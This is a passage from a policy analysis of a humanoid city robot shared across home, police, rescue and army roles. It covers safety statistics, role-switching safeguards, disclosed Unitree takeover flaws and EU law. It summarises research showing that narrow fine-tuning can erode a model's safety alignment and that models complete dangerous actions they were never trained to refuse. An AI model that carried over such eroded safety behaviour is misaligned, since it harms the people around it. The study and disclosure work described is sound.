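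Unarmed force raises a similar problem for the police role. The Massachusetts bill's ban on restraint would apply to police as well as private owners. This is a better safeguard than a ban on weapons alone, because an 80 kg robot can pin someone to a wall with its arms. But the bill has no exemption for rescue. If a fire brigade's robot held on to a panicking man in floodwater, that would be a crime under a strict reading of the bill, yet the National Guard could use the same robot to hold him without breaking this law. A better rule would permit restraint to save the person's own life and require a report afterwards.

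Privacy is a reason to separate unarmed roles too, since a shared robot would carry recordings of people's homes on police patrols. Buying a second robot for the police would largely solve this problem if the two robots did not share an online memory. It would also cost the city far less than proving that one robot always erases everything between shifts. Separating police and home roles is therefore more worthwhile than the letter's focus on weapons suggests.

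### When a home robot looks like a soldier

The signatories predicted that armed robots would damage public trust in all robots. Disputes in American cities provide some support for this, but they also show that people distrust unarmed robots. In 2021 the New York police cancelled a $94,000 lease for the robot dog Spot after complaints about privacy and aggressive policing. In 2023 the Los Angeles City Council delayed its decision on a donated robot dog for 60 days, despite assurances that nobody planned to arm it. A ban on weapons would probably not have satisfied the critics in either city. But these were political disputes in a few large cities, and New York brought its robot dog back in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how many households would refuse a robot helper.

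Distrust of the city robot could be dangerous. Someone who has watched the same model storm buildings on the news might hide from it in a flood or let go of its arm on the stairs. Too much trust could also be dangerous. Van Rooijen warns that as humanoids become familiar in civilian life, people may misjudge the danger from an armed one, and a child used to a friendly robot at home might run up to a similar one at a checkpoint.

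LeBlanc has also suggested that the Phantom could confuse the enemy because it gives off heat much as a person does. Soldiers who have learned to shoot at humanlike shapes might then fire at a home robot near a window, or at the resident beside it.

Makers could reduce these risks by giving home robots a distinctive body and bright colours, which would cost much less than a separate set of motors and software. Armies are unlikely to mark their robots this way, since bright colours would make them easy targets. The scheme would fail if an army copied the household design to get closer to its enemies, because people would then have reason to fear every robot that looked like a home helper.

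## Whether safety evidence from one role counts in another

Even if separate machines do the armed work, the city robot still has four unarmed jobs. If it works in people's homes for two years without hurting anyone and the fire brigade then asks to borrow it, the four views disagree about how much those two years should count. Under separate approval they count for little, because the approval was for housework. The case for a shared safety layer depends on counting them almost in full, since its appeal is that engineers certify the layer only once. People who test the robot's judgement expect its behaviour in a kitchen to partly predict its behaviour in a flood. Keeping armed and civilian robots apart avoids the problem only if the two machines also run different models.

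*I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) quotes the common principle that a safety-critical system needs its safety assured again when its operational context changes. The principle does not specify how much of the old evidence engineers may reuse. They often reuse the safety argument as a template, with blanks for the details of each system. This saves writing, but the details they fill in still need evidence that holds in the new role.

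### How many clean hours a low failure rate needs

Even within one role, it takes a great deal of trouble-free running to show that serious failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, meaning that the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

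$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Performance level d requires a robot to fail less than once in a million hours. If each hour counts as a trial, showing that a robot meets this limit takes about three million hours without a failure. One robot would have to run continuously for 342 years. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would need just over a year, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

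The exact form is better for small numbers of trials. Ding and colleagues cut communication in twelve trials and their humanoid never fell, which gives an upper bound on the chance of a fall of 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have a 7% chance of passing all twelve. The team's test plan calls for 20 to 30 trials of each scenario where resources allow, and 30 trials without a fall would lower the bound to about 9.5%.

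Real operating hours are also less independent than the formula assumes. A thousand hours in one kitchen provide less evidence than one hour in each of a thousand kitchens, because the robot keeps encountering the same hazards, such as a particular glass door.

### A good average can hide a dangerous role

A fleet may have many hours of operation in total but very few in its most dangerous role. The figures below are invented and leave out army supply, which has no hours in peacetime and therefore no record.

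| Role | Share of hours | Failures per hour | Contribution to the pooled rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home help | 98% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| Police patrol | 1.5% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| Flood rescue | 0.5% | 10⁻³ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 82% |
| All roles | 100% | | 6.13 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |

In 100,000 test hours, this fleet would have 0.613 failures on average, so the chance that the maker would see none is e^(−0.613), or about 54%.

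A regulator who saw only the pooled rate would not know that the robot is a thousand times as dangerous in a rescue as in a home. The pooled rate falls within the band for performance level b, but the rescue rate is ten times the upper limit for level a, the lowest grade. The regulator would also not know that only 500 of the 100,000 test hours involved rescue. 500 hours without a failure show only that the robot fails less than about once in 167 hours.

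The pooled rate also changes with the share of hours spent in each role, even if the robot stays the same. If the maker sold enough home robots to increase home hours tenfold, the pooled rate would fall to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, although every rescue would be as dangerous as before. If a wet year tripled the share of rescue hours, the rate would rise to about 16 × 10⁻⁶. Regulators should therefore ask for a separate figure for each role. Sinha and colleagues also want safety metrics that separate failures by severity, since counting a broken plate and a drowned casualty as equal failures can be just as misleading.

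Separate figures for each role are very hard to obtain. Showing that the failure rate in rescue work is below one in a million hours would take three million hours of rescue work without a failure. If rescue takes up 0.5% of the fleet's time, the fleet would have to work 600 million hours in total, equivalent to about 205,000 robots working eight hours a day for a year. No city will have this evidence, so any safety case for a rescue robot has to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere.

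### What can carry over

Supporters of a shared layer can fairly argue that 98,000 failure-free hours in homes are some evidence of safety in fire brigade work, but only if engineers have good evidence that the rescue failure rate is at most *k* times the home rate. The home hours give an upper bound of 3/98,000, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, on the home rate. If *k* is 10, the bound for rescue is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 20 times as tight as the bound from the 500 rescue hours alone. But in the invented fleet the true ratio is 1,000, so the robot would fail more than three times as often as this bound allows.

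Safety evidence for mechanical parts often carries over from one role to another. In the Siemens emergency-stop design that Ding and colleagues used for comparison, the failure rate of the contactors depends on how many times they switch, so an engineer who counts the switching can apply a contactor's record to any machine. The same could be done for a robot's knee by counting steps and loads instead of hours. Neural networks have no such unit, so nobody knows how many hours of recognising people in kitchens are equivalent to one hour of recognising them in smoke.

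| Evidence from home help | Whether it holds in rescue or on patrol |
|---|---|
| Joint wear | Largely, if engineers count movements and loads. Carrying a casualty wears a knee faster than carrying laundry. |
| Battery life | Largely, at similar temperatures and loads. Cold water and heavy lifting need new tests. |
| Balance | On similar ground with a similar load, such as dry stairs. Mud and moving water are different. |
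| Recognising people | Doubtful. Smoke and spray spoil the image, and people in a crowd hide one another. |
| Following orders | Doubtful. At home one resident asks calmly, while in a flood several frightened people may shout at once. |

Whether safety evidence carries over to another role depends on the kind of evidence as well as the part of the robot it covers. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from methods that have only worked in tests. A proof that a barrier function keeps the robot away from people holds in every role where its assumptions hold, and an engineer can check some of those assumptions, such as how hard the robot can brake on wet concrete. A failure rate measured in kitchens has no comparable list of assumptions to check. Evidence about the shared layer is therefore easier to carry over, but only for the layer's simplest functions.

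### Driverless cars in new cities and weather

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because they have long records in a single role. When California let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, it allowed them only on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain, fog or smoke. Cruise needed further permission from regulators to run at other times and in more of the city. Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but in San Francisco it went back to using a human driver ready to take over, then carried its own employees before the public. It also sent cars with human drivers to Buffalo, New York, to learn about snow.

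Arizona and Texas required much less of the companies than California did, so some of this repetition was voluntary. Engineers with millions of miles of data evidently didn't trust it to cover a new city. However, some of what Waymo had learned clearly carried over. The company took more than three years to get from its public opening in Phoenix to one in San Francisco, then added Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta within about a year.

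A long safety record can also be a poor guide to a rare situation, even in a familiar city. In October 2023 another car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise vehicle then pulled over, as it would after an ordinary collision, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Pulling over is usually safe, but thousands of uneventful examples would have been weak evidence that it was safe with someone under the car.

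The city robot should need at least as much safety evidence as these companies provided. Moving a robot from a kitchen to a patrol changes its purpose and rules as well as its surroundings, whereas a car that moves from Phoenix to San Francisco still carries passengers under traffic law. Sinha and colleagues recommend evaluating robots continuously rather than once, and describe continuous evaluation as standard in autonomous driving.

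### Robot models in unfamiliar settings

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that robot models can fail after changes much smaller than a move to a new role. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed seven conditions in a set of simulated tasks, including the lighting, the layout and the wording of the instruction. Models did worst when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position changed. Rewording the instruction had the second-smallest effect, but still lowered the average success rate by about 25 percentage points. The viewpoint of the city robot's head camera would change routinely, for example when the robot crouches beside a casualty.

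Developers can largely fix a weakness once they know about it. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, lost 16 percentage points when the cameras moved to positions that were not in its training data, while a model designed for such changes lost less than one. Tests on a real robot were less uniform. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a model trained to cope with new viewpoints succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, but in only 14 of 30 at one with a headphone stand, where a conventionally trained model succeeded in five. The stand needs finer alignment, and a new viewpoint makes depth harder to judge. Since the result with the lid did not carry over to the stand, there is little reason to expect evidence from a kitchen to carry over to a flooded street.

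These experiments measure whether the robot finished its task, and a failure such as missing a headphone stand is harmless. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests safety more directly. It uses pairs of scenes that require the same movement but differ in what that movement means. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a stove. The team trained four models on the safe versions only. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. Tests on a real robot arm showed the same problem.

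The team also added examples of refusal to the training data, but the models tended to learn superficial cues, which failed when safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike. The locked door in the flood is an extreme case because it looks identical in all four roles.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how far the robot got towards each dangerous result. A robot that drops the power bank on its way to the stove looks safe if the test counts only completed actions. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on an old safety record, since the robot may have been harmless because it was clumsy. If so, a more skilful model with the same judgement could start causing harm.

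### Simulation and a few real trials

Nobody can flood hundreds of streets to test a robot, so much of the evidence for a rescue role would have to come from simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, show how to use a simulator without assuming that it is accurate. They run a small number *n* of real trials and simulate each of them as well, then run a much larger number *N* of extra simulations. In its simplest form, their estimate of real performance is

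$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{extra simulations}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)}_{\text{correction}}$$

where *Y* is the score in a real trial and *f* the score in a simulated one. For example, suppose that the robot scores 90% in 2,000 extra simulations. In 60 paired trials, it averages 88% in simulation and 80% in reality. The correction is minus 8 points, so the estimate is 82%. The method also gives a confidence interval, which stays valid even if the simulator is badly wrong, though a bad simulator makes it wider.

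The team tested this with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one model, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and simulation cut the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than a quarter. For a second model, the correlation was 0.59 and the cut was just over a fifth. When the team left out one of the second model's four starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed, even though the model, robot and simulator were the same. A simulator that has proved useful for housework may therefore be worthless for rescue, so it needs to be checked against real rescue trials.

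Those trials must also take place in the conditions where the robot will work, because the guarantee covers only the range of environments the testers sampled. The method estimates average performance, and with 60 real trials and 700 extra simulations, the interval for the first model was still 16 points wide at 90% confidence. An interval that wide could help a city reject a poor robot, but it can't show that a robot drops a casualty less than once in a million hours.

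### What retraining does to the old evidence

A robot that learns a new role may get worse at its old one. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on five real tasks for one arm and five for two arms, such as stacking objects and folding clothes. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial success.

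| Training method | Average score, one arm | Average score, two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One model, all tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One model, one task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, replaying old recordings | 97.2 | 97.2 |

By the time the model had learned the fifth one-arm task, its score on the second had fallen to zero. Replay, which mixes some recordings of earlier tasks into the new training, prevented nearly all of this loss, even when the team kept only 2% of the recordings.

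*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulation, despite its more optimistic title. Success on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 points on average without replay, and by at most about 8 points with it. The models could recover lost skills after a little retraining, but a resident might need help on the stairs before anyone notices the loss. Zhu and colleagues think that simulated tests understate forgetting, partly because their tasks are too alike and may already be in the models' original training data.

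Replay would be harder to arrange across the city robot's roles. To add patrol work without losing household skills, the maker would have to keep recordings of housework and train the police version on them. It could stage the recordings in a laboratory, but residents might reasonably object to the use of recordings from their homes. An army would be even less willing to share its recordings with a household-robot company. Replay also preserves only the behavior that the recordings show. If hardly any of them show the robot pausing for a toddler, the robot could lose that habit and still score 97 on folding clothes.

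Retraining may also affect behaviour unrelated to the new job. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small vision-language model on 1,500 pictures of faces with racist answers. They asked it about unrelated pictures, and another AI model rated the worst of three answers for harmfulness. The average score rose from about 1 to 71 out of 100. When only a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the average reached 39. The model trained only on harmful examples scored 41 on questions without pictures, so a text-only test would have missed much of the damage. The experiment involved no robot and used deliberately harmful data, but police recordings labelled by officers with biased ideas of who looks suspicious could contain a milder form of the same bias.

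The effect may be less general than it appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in language models but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. The benefit of a quick fix reported in earlier work also largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A maker therefore can't assume either that retraining a robot for patrol will make it behave worse at home or that it won't. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that existing safety tests measure a model at a single moment, not how retraining changes it. For the city robot, the maker should run the same household tests before and after adding the police role, both in writing and on the robot itself.

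Even a good result on those tests would not fully restore the old record, because the clean hours belong to the previous version of the model. If the maker retrained the model every month, about 12,300 robots would have to work eight hours a day to collect three million hours on one version. If it kept each version for a year, about 1,000 robots would be enough.

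## Whether a robot can change roles safely

The city could have good evidence for each of its robot's four roles and still endanger people if the robot goes on patrol with its rescue rules active. Changing roles is therefore a safety function, as mode selection can be under ISO 13849-1. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also has separate safety requirements for mode selection and for protection against corruption.

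*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as an operating state with its own behaviours, goals and priorities. A robot's role fits this definition, but it also depends on someone's authority.

### A changeover in eight steps

Suppose the city robot is carrying hot soup upstairs to a resident when it receives an order to join a police patrol. A cautious changeover could go as follows.

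1. The robot delivers the soup, checks that nobody is leaning on it and sits down in a charging frame. If it stayed standing, a software restart could make it fall.
2. It checks who sent the order and whether that person has the authority to give it. A genuine police account shows that the sender is an officer, but not that the city has assigned her this robot today. The order should name the robot, the role, the place and the hours, and carry digital signatures from both the service releasing the robot and the service receiving it.
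3. It confirms where it is and what equipment it has. A chip can identify a winch, and the motors can check its weight. Location is weaker evidence, because a patrol and a home visit may take place in the same building.
4. It loads the patrol limits and permissions as a single package. The home package stays in place until the new one is complete and its checksum is correct, so the robot never combines the force limits of one role with the permissions of another.
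5. It locks the household's recordings so that the police can't open them.
6. It tests the new settings. For example, the safety layer receives a simulated person one metre away and a command to approach too fast, and should reduce the speed to the patrol limit. This tests the limits themselves, whereas reading the name of the loaded file would not.
7. It shows its new role on a permanent display and announces it to people nearby.
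8. An authorised person confirms the role, and only then does the safety layer allow the robot to move.

The last two steps follow existing advice. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics* recommends giving clear notice of a change and keeping the mode visible at all times. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists requirements to notify the operator when safety-critical operations change mode and to have a person authorise a restart after an emergency stop. Releasing movement last resembles the cautious return of control in the drone framework by Desai and colleagues.

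Each step can fail, and most of the defences have gaps.

| Failure | Example | Main defence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong role | A dispatcher picks the wrong line on a screen, and the robot goes to a home with rescue limits. | Compare the order with the place, the equipment and the duty roster. | All three may fit both roles. |
| Half-completed switch | The battery dies while the new limits are loading. | Replace the whole package at once, or keep the old one. | A separate device, such as the display, may not update. |
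| Unauthorised switch | An intruder sends a false order. | Require two signatures, checked on a separate safety computer. | Someone may steal both keys or bribe an insider. |
| Switch refused in an emergency | The network fails in a flood, so the robot can't check the order. | Let a rescuer at the scene unlock a few life-saving actions for a short time. | An impostor may claim to be a rescuer. |
| People mistaken about the role | A resident thinks the patrol robot has come to help her. | Use a different colour, shape and voice for each role. | She may be blind, frightened or new to the city. |

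Hospitals use a similar emergency override for medical records. A doctor can open a patient's file without the usual permission, but the system records the access and someone reviews it later. The robot's override should let it force a door or carry someone out, but not follow a suspect or open a household's recordings.

### How many errors a fleet would make

Take again the fleet of 10,000 robots that each change role twice a day, but suppose that one change in 100,000, rather than one in a million, leaves a robot in the wrong role without anyone noticing. The number of such errors in a year is

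$$10{,}000 \times 2 \times 365 \times 10^{-5} = 73$$

Most of these errors might do no harm, because rescue rules and home rules agree on tasks such as carrying laundry. But the error rate is high by the standards of functional safety. If each robot works eight hours a day, it changes role once every four hours, so the rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ errors per working hour. If engineers counted every such error as a dangerous failure, this rate would only meet performance level c. Level d would require fewer than one error in 250,000 changes, and level e fewer than one in 2.5 million.

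Independent checks quickly reduce the number of wrong orders. If dispatchers send the wrong role once in 1,000 changes, the fleet receives 7,300 wrong orders a year. A check that catches 99% of them leaves 73, and a second that catches 99% of those leaves fewer than one. But if both checks rely on the same roster and the roster is wrong, the second check adds nothing.

Finding errors sooner also helps. If each of the 73 errors lasted for a four-hour shift, the fleet would spend about 290 hours a year in the wrong role. If a supervisor noticed each one within five minutes, the total would be at most about six hours.

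Role changes are easier to test than driving or rescue work, because the fleet makes 20,000 of them a day. By the rule of three, 300,000 changes without an error would show that the error rate is below one in 100,000, and the fleet would make that many in 15 days. But a robot's log would record an undetected error as a success, so someone would have to compare the roles in the logs with what the robots were supposed to be doing.

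### What pilots and drivers show about mode confusion

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, crashed into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet per minute, according to *Airbus A320-111* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the normal rate as 800 feet per minute, about a quarter of that.

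One button switched the autopilot between descent angle and vertical speed, and both settings appeared in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The French investigators considered it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood or wrongly set the mode, but they could not prove it. They also found that the pilots communicated poorly and concentrated on their lateral course. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, which might have alerted them in time.

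The window also correctly named the active mode. Certification rules already required an indication of the active mode, and the position of the button did not count as one. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for an angle. A small label on the city robot reading "PATROL" instead of "HOME" would repeat the original mistake.

In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the French Commission of Investigation could not rule out similar lapses in cross-checking, whatever the crew's level of training. It also asked regulators to reassess how often an autopilot mode could fail without the system detecting it, and how long crews would take to notice and correct the failure. Robot regulators could ask for the same two figures.

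The Commission also examined a fault, found in another A320's control unit later in 1992, that could corrupt a setting on its way to the autopilot. It thought the fault very unlikely to have caused the crash. The fault is still a good reason for the robot's display to show the limits in force as well as the requested role.

Car drivers make mode errors too. In 2016 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.1 million cars with an electronic gear lever that sprang back to the same position after every use. Some drivers got out believing they had selected "park", and the cars rolled away. The cars already warned drivers who opened the door while in another gear. The company added software that put the car in park automatically, which suggests that warnings alone are a weak defence.

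Automation can also change where people look. In a driving simulator, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers took longer to look at the speedometer under automation than when they drove themselves. Looking later is not the same as mistaking the mode, so this evidence is only indirect. But it suggests that a police officer who supervises a robot all afternoon may not look at its role display often.

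Passers-by are harder to protect than pilots or officers. Within a month of the Strasbourg crash, the French authorities warned A320 operators about confusing the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). A city can warn its officers in the same way, but it cannot reach everyone who might meet the robot in a stairwell.

### Protecting the role setting from intruders

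Commercial humanoids have had serious security flaws. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that a nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot, and a compromised robot could then attack others within range. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

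Makris was particularly worried because police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected robot dogs. Earlier, after researchers found a flaw in an older robot dog, Unitree said that its newer dogs and its humanoids were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). That may have been true of the older flaw, but within six months researchers found a different one in the newer machines.

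In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme, another researcher, disclosed two ways to take over the computer that controls walking in the G1 EDU, a version of the G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that one relied on a gap in Unitree's online service, which checked that a user's account was valid but not that the account owned the robot. Step 2 has to prevent this same confusion of identity with authority. Unitree closed the gap in July 2026, but at the end of August no public information confirmed which version of the robot's own software fixed the two flaws.

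These findings concern one company, partly because its robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy. Other makers have published policies for handling reports of flaws. UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the company to acknowledging reports within five working days. That is reasonable for most flaws but slow for one that spreads between robots. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* limits fixes to a product's support period. A city should therefore stop using a robot in more than one role once its support ends, even if the robot still works.

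An intruder who controls the robot's main computer can change any role setting stored there and make the display show anything. The role, its limits and the keys for checking orders should therefore be stored on a separate safety computer, which also controls the display. An intruder on the main computer could then still make the robot behave badly within its current role's limits, but could not give it another role's permissions.

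### What the robot should remember

A robot lent to the police after doing housework might hold a map of the flat, a recording of an argument and a note that its left knee is wearing out. Borrowing the robot doesn't give the police a right to the recording, but they need to know about the knee. A sensible rule would carry over mechanical faults and safety incidents, encrypt household data with a key the police don't hold, and delete whatever nobody needs. Deleting everything would be simpler but could destroy evidence of an injury.

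Locking the data inside the robot doesn't protect copies that have already left it. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that a Unitree G1 sent audio, visual and spatial data to outside servers without asking or notifying the user. He runs a company that sells robot security, but IEEE Spectrum's report on the other flaws also mentions this finding. A city would have to check the robot's network traffic as well as its memory.

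A robot that visits several sensitive places can carry data between them. Spider's Web's *Edward Warchocki to idealny szpieg. Luka pokazuje, jakie ryzyko stwarzają chińskie roboty* (2026) describes a G1 robot that became a celebrity in Poland under the name Edward Warchocki and visited both the parliament and a naval port. The article reports no evidence that anyone took control of it, but even an owner with harmless intentions could have brought recordings of one site into the other.

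Old memories can also affect how the robot behaves. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, warn that corrupted memory can make unsafe behaviour persist, and that stored memory can leak private data. Even accurate memories can mislead a robot in a new role. For example, a robot may have learned as a home help that the residents of flat 12 like it to walk straight in, but it should not do so on patrol. Permissions should therefore come only from the current role's package. If the maker has used household recordings to retrain the model, locking the recordings doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

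### Which role should be the default

The robot needs a default role for when it starts up, when a change of role fails and when it loses contact with the city. No role is strictest in every respect, so the default can't simply be the strictest one. For example, if a robot holding a man in floodwater lost its connection and went back to the settings for its domestic role, the lower force limit could make it let go of him.

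When the robot starts up in its charging frame, a neutral state is better than any of the four roles. In this state, the robot would stay seated, keep its hands still and call a person. If it loses contact during a job, it should usually keep its current role until it has handed over anyone who depends on it, and then enter the neutral state. The same applies if its order expires while it is carrying someone.

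Sometimes the robot must act without knowing its role. Let *q* be the probability that it is really needed for rescue, *H*ₛ the harm if it wrongly follows home rules in a rescue, and *H*ₚ the harm if it wrongly follows rescue rules in a home. Home rules are the better default if

$$(1-q)\,H_p > q\,H_s$$

If a strict error in a rescue is 20 times as harmful as a permissive error at home, home rules and rescue rules have equal expected harm when *q* is 1/21, or about 4.8%. On an ordinary day, when rescue might take up 0.5% of the robot's time, home rules are the better choice. During a flood, *q* could easily be 30%, and rescue rules would be better. The city could change the default when it declares an emergency, but a false declaration would loosen the limits on every robot that was unsure of its role, so the declaration would need at least as much protection as an order to a single robot.

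### Command or workshop

In a supervised workshop changeover, a technician checks the order, fits the equipment, watches the test and signs for the result. This guards against a forged message better than software alone does, and gives investigators a person to question. But technicians make mistakes, especially after checking 30 identical robots in a day, so the automatic checks should stay.

The US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship shows how such plans can go wrong. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a design with interchangeable equipment for fighting surface ships, hunting submarines and clearing mines. Hackaday's *US Navy Looking to Retire Futuristic Prototype Ships* (2020) reports that a well-trained crew could change the equipment in 92 hours under controlled conditions, but that a change took a week or more on average. In 2016 the Navy decided to assign specific equipment to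 each deployed ship. Changing a robot's hands is far easier than refitting a warship, but a city might also find that it rarely uses an ability it has paid for.

Changing roles in a workshop would be too expensive if robots changed very often. If each change took a technician 15 minutes, the fleet's 20,000 changes a day would need 625 technicians working eight-hour shifts. With one change per robot per week, about 63 technicians could do the work. Undetected errors would also fall from 73 a year to about five, even if the technicians were no better than software at catching them.

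Most changes of role can wait for a technician.

| Change | Usual notice | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Home help to a planned patrol | Days | Workshop |
| Any role to army supply | Days or weeks | Workshop, with new equipment |
| Home help to rescue in a river flood | Hours or days | Workshop, once forecasters issue a warning |
| Home help to rescue in a fire or flash flood | Minutes or none | Command, with a few extra permissions |
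| Flood rescue to home help | Days | Workshop, after cleaning and inspection |

Only sudden emergencies give the city a strong reason to switch a robot's role by command, and it could avoid many of those switches too. If a fire starts while the robot is helping a resident, its home role should already allow it to call the fire brigade, break a window and carry her out. If the city included and tested these actions in the home role, it would not have to rely on a role switch working in a smoke-filled flat with no network.

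## Which laws apply when a robot moves between civilian, police and military use

When the city lends its robot to the army, some of the laws that applied to the robot in the kitchen stop applying and others continue. Whether European machinery law applies depends mainly on what the maker designed the machine for, while the European Union's AI Act applies based on what people use the AI for. Police law depends on who uses force and why, and the rules on new weapons cover only weapons and ways of fighting. No single authority is responsible for checking the robot against all these laws.

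### Home help in Europe

From 20 January 2027, the main product law for the robot will be the Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A Wi-Fi-connected robot sold only to families might count as an appliance, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. The city's robot almost certainly wouldn't, because a public body runs it and intends it for much more than housework. Two identical robots in neighbouring flats could therefore come under different safety laws.

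For most machines, nobody outside the company checks the design before sale. The maker compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU law. It must keep the file for ten years for national inspectors, who can demand source code if they need it to check safety.

Some products also need approval from a notified body, a testing organisation that a government has authorised. These include machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. The Regulation's definitions don't cover "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning in kitchens would clearly qualify, but a maker could argue that a network it trained at the factory and no longer updates does not evolve. If that argument succeeded, a neural network could replace the light curtain without any outside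 check.

Other requirements fit a general-purpose humanoid badly. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space", but the maker could define the task as "housework", which would rule out very little. Machines must also be stable enough not to fall over. Where current technology can't meet a requirement, the maker has to get as close as possible, and makers of walking robots will probably rely on this allowance.

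The rule on operating modes is more useful. It requires a machine whose modes need different protective measures to have a selector that locks in each position, or another method that reserves certain functions for certain operators. This would allow an authorised officer to change the robot's role by electronic order, but would not allow a robot that changed role on anyone's spoken order.

### The 2026 change to the AI rules

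The AI Act would have placed a second set of duties on AI that keeps a machine safe. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, so most of it no longer applies directly to this AI. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on risk management, human oversight and reporting serious incidents.

The makers' complaint about overlapping laws had some merit, and Perlo and colleagues had also criticised the two laws for creating confusing, tangled requirements for robots. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), Germany, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML lobbied for the change, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally pushed for it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational-safety body KAN, describes the amendment as a late proposal that long remained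 contentious.

It is still unclear how much protection the new arrangement gives. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a paper from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, points out that the arrangement's effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules cover products that go on sale after this date |
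| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for listed high-risk uses, including some police uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The Commission's AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

For about 18 months, the new machinery law will therefore apply without its detailed AI requirements. Even after that, those requirements might not apply to a frozen network, because the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if product law requires an outside assessment.

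### Flood rescue

Rescue services don't have a general exemption from machinery law. The European Commission explains in its guide to the older directive that the directive covers firefighters' machines even where the fire service is part of the military.

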